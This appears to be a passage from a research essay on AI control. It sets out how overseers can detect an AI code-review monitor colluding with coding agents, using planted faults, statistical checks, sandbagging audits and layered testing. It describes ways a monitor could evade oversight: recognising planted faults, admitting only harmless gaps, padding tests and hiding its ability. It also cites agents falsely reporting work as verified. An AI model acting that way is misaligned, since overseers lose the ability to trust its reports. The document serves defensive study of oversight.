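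Before using the planted faults, the overseer can ask a separate model to tell them from real faults in past changes. Comparing them with sound changes would be misleading, because a model could tell the two apart just by finding the fault. An AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, is a good sign, though the monitor may notice a difference that the other model misses. The overseer could ask the monitor itself, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

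A more direct check is to compare the monitor's detection rates for planted and real faults. The overseer can have people thoroughly examine a random sample of changes and see how many of the real faults the monitor's tests exposed. The sample has to include changes the monitor rejected, because using only cleared changes would leave out most of its successes. If the monitor finds 90% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones, it may be recognising the planted faults as planted, or they may be easier to find. Either way, its score on planted faults is a poor measure of how it handles real ones.

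### Frequency, safety and renewal

Planting faults too often could reveal the test to the monitor, but planting them rarely makes the test slow. If real faults occur in 2% of changes and the overseer plants faults in another 2%, it takes 2,500 changes to plant 50. A monitor that reviews each change in a new conversation can't count how often faults appear, so the overseer can probably plant them more often. Several faults in one change would be a more obvious sign of a test.

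The planted faults should also match the mix of real ones. If a tenth of real faults involve permissions, about a tenth of the planted ones should too, or the average score will not reflect normal work. The overseer can still plant extra faults of a rare but dangerous kind, as long as each one gets less weight in the average.

The main safety risk is that a planted fault reaches customers. This is most likely when the monitor fails the test, because it then approves a change the overseer knows is faulty. The release system should check every approved change against a private list of planted faults and block any match. This check has to come after the monitor's report, and neither the monitor nor the coding agent should be able to read the list. The faulty code should stay in a separate copy of the project, so that nobody builds on it or has to remember to remove it.

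Planted faults also become less useful once the monitor can recognise them. Airport screeners learn immediately that a threat was fake, which is useful for training, but telling a monitor would help it recognise the next one. The overseer needs new faults if the developer trains the monitor on the old ones, or if records of them end up in the training data for a later model. The overseer should keep some faults out of training altogether and replace each one after a few uses with a different kind of fault, rather than the same bug in another file.

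## Judging what a shortfall means and what to do about it

Planted faults and comparisons with a baseline can both reveal a shortfall, meaning that the monitor's tests expose clearly fewer faults than an honest, competent monitor's should. The overseer then has to decide what to conclude about the monitor and what to do with the work it cleared.

### Why a shortfall says little about motive

Suppose 1% of monitors collude, and that 90% of colluding monitors and 30% of honest ones show a shortfall. Out of 1,000 monitors, 9 of the 10 colluding ones and 297 of the 990 honest ones fall short. Only 9 of these 306 monitors, or about 3%, are colluding. A shortfall therefore roughly triples the probability that a monitor is colluding, but the monitor is still very probably honest.

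The 30% could easily be too low. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined every run in which a coding agent failed to deliver a working program. In 75.3% of them, the agent skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or tested a stand-in instead. In one example, an agent's test of an internal routine could pass while the live service kept its old behaviour. These agents had no obvious reason to hide anything. The figure covers only failed runs, so it isn't the rate for all work. But if 60% of honest monitors fell short, a shortfall would raise the chance of collusion only to 1.5%.

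Human auditors often fall short too. Munter (2024), in *An Investor Protection Call for a Commitment to Professional Skepticism*, reports that inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion in 29% of the audits inspected in 2020, 34% in 2021 and 40% in 2022. The board links the increase partly to inexperienced staff and poor supervision. Some firms also blamed their technology, bad project management and relying too much on the previous year's results.

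A shortfall seldom means that the conclusion was wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality, only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The center represents the audit profession, and companies can correct only the errors that someone finds, so the true number of wrong conclusions may be higher. Similarly, if 98% of code changes are sound, most of those that a monitor barely tested are sound too.

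The starting probability of collusion matters as much as the shortfall. An overseer who had good reason to put it at 20% would raise it to 43% after seeing the same shortfall.

### Checks that separate the causes

To learn more about the cause, the overseer can repeat the review in a new conversation with one thing changed and see whether the monitor's tests gain detection power. The table shows the result to expect for each cause. These expectations follow from the definitions of the causes, and apparently nobody has tried these checks on a monitor that reviews code.

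| What the overseer changes | Lack of skill | Saving effort | Ordinary bias | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a larger budget | More tests, but few better ones | Better tests, if cost was the reason | Little change | More tests, but none likely to expose the fault |
| Gives explicit instructions | Better tests, if the monitor can write them | Better tests | Better tests, but perhaps a lenient reading of the results | Only the tests the instructions name |
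| Asks what was left untested | The monitor can't name the gap | The monitor admits the gap | The monitor plays the gap down | The monitor admits only harmless gaps |
| Trains or prompts for full ability | Gradual improvement | Rapid improvement | Some improvement, if the examples counter the bias | Rapid improvement, if the training works |
| Names a different author | No change | No change | Better tests, if the stated author matters | Better tests, if the monitor believes it |

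### A larger budget and clearer instructions

Testing a monitor with a larger budget is informative only if the monitor uses the extra budget. Zeng, Liu and Lin (*Multi-step SWE*, 2026) gave nine current models 69 long programming tasks divided into steps, with a limit of two to four hours per step. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the available time. Agents cited the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of the sampled final reports on failed steps. Zeng and colleagues say they can't tell whether a larger budget would have helped, because failing agents seldom used the one they had. A monitor that does no better with a larger budget may still be saving effort out of habit.

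The date a shortfall began can be more useful. Nolan reports that a director at the chip company AMD examined nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If a monitor's tests get worse on every kind of change after an update, the update is a much more likely cause than collusion.

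An overseer can find out whether the monitor is able to run a test by explicitly telling it to. If the monitor correctly restores a suspended account and compares all its permissions with the list when told to, it had the skill. But this doesn't explain why it left the test out before. Honest agents also do better when they get instructions in stages. Feng and colleagues found that agents completed 51.6% of tasks this way and 40.3% when they received all the requirements at once, although the stages also gave them more rounds of work. A colluding monitor would probably obey a specific instruction too, because refusing would look suspicious.

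A broader instruction, such as "test every way an account can change status", can reveal more. A capable monitor should realise that this includes restoring an account. If it repeatedly tests all the other changes but omits the one with the fault, lack of skill becomes a less convincing explanation.

### Asking what was left undone

Asking the monitor what it didn't test takes almost no effort. A monitor that skipped tests to save effort may well admit it, as the agents Greenblatt used generally did. A monitor that lacks skill can't name a test it never thought of. A colluding monitor could truthfully list several trivial omissions and leave out the one that matters.

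A wrong answer doesn't show what caused it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to re-check a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column was missing. The study lists the cause of the agent's wrong answer as "Cannot Determine".

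Models also differ in how often they report gaps. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the two Claude models reported specific gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. The absence of a reported gap is therefore more informative when the model usually reports them.

The question can also mislead the monitor. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, found that agents sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that an issue existed. One agent kept asking him where the issue was when there was none. An overseer should therefore ask the same question after every review, including reviews of changes that have no issues, and use the answers as a list of further tests to run.

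### Drawing out full ability

Developers can try to draw out a monitor's full ability with better prompts, worked examples or a little extra training. If a handful of examples greatly improves its tests, it probably had most of the skill already. That makes lack of skill a less likely cause of the shortfall, but it doesn't distinguish between saving effort, ordinary bias and collusion.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried to diagnose a similar problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means that a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to work out which ones. After 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, the investigators had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80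 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at diagnosing it. Training on a single correct example of the task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging. An overseer could also train a monitor that tests poorly, without first determining why it does.

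These results have important limits. The researchers had trained the models to underperform, which may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model developed for its own reasons. The tasks also had clear right answers, whereas there are many ways to test a change. Finally, examples from tasks on which the models were not underperforming didn't help, so examples of thorough tests of login code might not help a monitor that neglects permissions code.

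### How much a contrast between authors proves

Lack of skill and saving effort don't depend on who wrote the code. If a monitor with a shortfall tests identical code much better when it believes a stranger wrote it, that is evidence against both explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of colluding monitors and 2% of honest ones show this difference, which makes it 30 times as likely under collusion. The shortfall had already brought the odds of collusion to 9 to 297, or 1 to 33. The difference raises them to 30 to 33, a probability of about 48%.

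This calculation assumes that the contrast is fresh evidence, so the overseer should measure it on new cases.

Ordinary bias makes the contrast weaker evidence of collusion, because a monitor can be lenient towards its own work without planning to let harm through. Suppose one in ten honest monitors with a shortfall has this bias and shows the contrast as often as a colluding monitor does. The contrast then appears in about 8% of all honest monitors with a shortfall instead of 2%, and a monitor that shows it has only a 19% probability of colluding. If half have the bias, that probability is below 6%. Khullar and colleagues similarly warn, based on their experiments on self-attribution bias, that failures resembling collusion may not be decisive evidence of scheming.

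If the overseer finds no contrast, that proves little, because the monitor may ignore the stated author or recognise the code anyway.

### Whether the monitor avoids the fault

An overseer can learn more by varying the fault than by varying the author. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how psychologists check whether someone is faking an impairment. They ask multiple-choice questions, on which a person who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance. Someone who scores significantly below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them.

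In the permissions example, the overseer could prepare pairs of changes that differ only in whether restored accounts work correctly. A monitor that can't detect the fault has no reason to test restored accounts less often in the faulty versions, and an honest monitor that does detect it should test them more often. Suppose the monitor tests restored accounts in 40 of 100 sound versions but 10 of the 100 faulty ones. The difference is more than five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

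There can still be an innocent explanation. If the fault is a missing piece of code, an investigator reading the faulty version has less to prompt it to run the test. The overseer should therefore give the same pairs to a baseline investigator and see whether its tests change in the same way. A reluctance to run tests that might fail, which Greenblatt thought he saw in agents checking their own work, would also produce this pattern without any plan to deceive.

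A dishonest monitor may not show the pattern, either because it runs a weak test of restored accounts in both versions or because it recognises the planted faults. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small language models told to underperform also failed to produce the expected pattern. They favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right ones. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a series of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. The test comes from a simple theoretical model, so an overseer would have to validate it on monitors whose motives are already known.

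### The cost of a false accusation

At a 48% probability of collusion, an overseer who concluded that the monitor was colluding would be wrong slightly more often than right. If the overseer replaced it with a weaker trusted model, that model might miss faults the original monitor would have found. The overseer might also stop looking for the real cause, and if that was a vague instruction or a tight budget, the replacement would fall short too.

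Audit inspectors avoid this problem by separating what they found from what they conclude about the firm. The PCAOB states that the part of its reports listing deficiencies doesn't imply any conclusion about a firm's quality control. An overseer could similarly record that the monitor didn't test restored accounts, without claiming that it avoided them on purpose.

However, a 48% chance of collusion is too high for the overseer to keep relying on the monitor to choose the tests. The overseer needs responses that make sense whichever explanation is true.

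### Responses that need no finding of motive

The overseer can start by treating the change as unexamined and giving the clean report no weight. If the probability of a fault was 2% before the review, it goes back to 2%. This applies even if the monitor ran several tests that passed, because such passes can be very weak evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared coding agents on the same stages of the same tasks. The average pass rate on hidden tests was 52.9% when an agent's own final tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed.

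Next, the system should run the missing tests, which is more reliable than asking the monitor to look again. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that ten coding agents completed 95% of requests on average when each request stood alone, but only 51% when each one built on the last. They attribute the drop to mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed, and report that the agents couldn't catch these mistakes by reviewing the code either.

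The expected results for the missing tests should come from a source other than the monitor. Zeng and colleagues found that successful and failed attempts at the same step differed mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In failed attempts, agents often relied on tests they had written themselves, which repeated their misreading of the requirements. Successful agents compared their program with an independent standard or the original software.

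Someone other than the monitor should also read the existing log, because it may already contain evidence of a fault. In one failure that Zeng and colleagues describe, an agent saw an invalid value where the documentation required a zero. It accepted the value because the older code had produced the same one, and stopped with more than three hours left. A monitor might similarly notice an extra permission on an employee account and decide it was normal.

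If the shortfall recurs, the overseer can reduce the monitor's discretion by using more of the budget for required tests. The overseer can start with the kind of change where the shortfall appeared, and restore the monitor's discretion if its results on new cases improve. The overseer should also re-examine similar changes that the monitor cleared earlier, since it probably tested those badly too.

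A person should take over when the system can't run the missing test, when two investigators disagree about the right result, or when a mistake would be especially harmful. Time is limited, so the person should receive the monitor's report and the specific gap to investigate, such as "no test restored a suspended account".

### Why rewarding more tests can produce padding

A monitor rewarded for running more tests can get the reward by padding, which means running tests that lengthen the log without adding detection power. Padding also makes the monitor's report look more thorough, which would help a monitor that is trying to get the work cleared.

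Training has already had this kind of effect on how much models write. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who graded models' answers tended to prefer longer ones, so models learned to write longer answers. These cost more, so developers then rewarded shorter ones. Singhal says that rewarding brevity too strongly makes models do less than users asked without saying so.

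Rewarding the use of tools can go wrong in the same way. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn to answer questions by searching for information. When training mainly rewarded calling a search tool, agents overused a few tools, or called tools and then ignored the results. The study deliberately left out tools that run code, whose effects are easier to observe. But a monitor that runs code can also run a test whose result makes no difference to its report.

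One training method alters the evidence an agent has cited and rewards the agent if its judgement changes accordingly. An overseer could adapt this by changing one test result from a pass to a failure in a copy of the session, then having the monitor review the copy. If the monitor still reports no problems, it wasn't relying on that test result.

Penalties can remove the crudest padding from an investigation. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lean4AgenticRL* that if a judge expects repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent can run the same test command several times. Their training system checks for repeated and empty commands, and these checks can only lower an agent's score. Such checks would catch a monitor that ran an identical test ten times, but probably not one that tested ten employees with the same permissions.

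Longer lists of required steps have a similar weakness. The PCAOB's *The State of Audit Quality* reports that new checklists contributed to a fall in some firms' audit deficiencies, but warns against treating them as boxes to tick. A monitor could likewise tick off items without doing the work, unless each item requires a result that the system can check.

Rewarding the monitor for the faults its tests expose is safer. Suppose a monitor runs 20 tests on a program with ten known faults, and the tests expose six of them. The overseer can remove each test in turn and see whether the total falls. If three of the tests alone expose all six faults, the other 17 should earn nothing. The known faults have to cover more than the obvious cases, or this rule will discourage the unusual tests for which a strong monitor is most valuable.

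### A combined scheme

Suppose, for illustration, that coding agents submit 10,000 changes, of which ten are harmful. The monitor contributes nothing, either because it is colluding or because it can't find these faults. The overseer re-examines a random 5% of the changes it clears, using tests with 60% power. Each harmful change then has a 3% chance of detection, and the chance of catching at least one is:

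1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Now the overseer adds required tests with 50% power to every change. A harmful change gets past both measures with probability 0.5 × 0.97, or 48.5%, so the chance of catching at least one rises to:

1 − 0.485¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Yet about five of the ten harmful changes still pass. The table compares several versions of the scheme.

| Measures | Chance of catching at least one | Harmful changes that pass, on average |
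|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0% | 10 |
| Re-examination of 5% | 26% | 9.7 |
| Required tests | 99.9% | 5.0 |
| Required tests and re-examination of 5% | 99.9% | 4.9 |
| Required tests and re-examination of everything | Over 99.9% | 2.0 |

The required tests provide nearly all the protection here, but the small re-examination is still useful as a backup. If a coding agent chose only faults that the required tests couldn't detect, the overseer would be left with the 26%. Re-examination also helps the overseer discover that the monitor is contributing nothing.

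The 99.9% applies only if the ten harmful changes contain unrelated faults. If they all contain the same kind of fault, and there is a 50% chance that the required tests can't detect that kind at all, the chance of catching at least one falls to 63%.

Catching one harmful change can help the overseer find the others. Once someone has confirmed the fault, the overseer can stop accepting work from the coding agent responsible and re-examine everything it has submitted. If that agent wrote all ten harmful changes, these steps would reduce the number that remain from about five to two. Re-examining thousands of changes takes a lot of work, but the overseer only has to do it after a confirmed fault.

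The confirmation matters because most alarms may be false. If the required tests wrongly fail 1% of sound changes, the overseer will get about 100 false alarms along with the five real ones. When a test fails, the overseer should therefore examine the change more closely before drawing conclusions about the coding agent or the monitor.

Even if the overseer runs the required tests and re-examines every change, the chance of stopping all ten harmful changes is about 11%. A 90% chance of stopping them all would require a combined detection power of about 99%.
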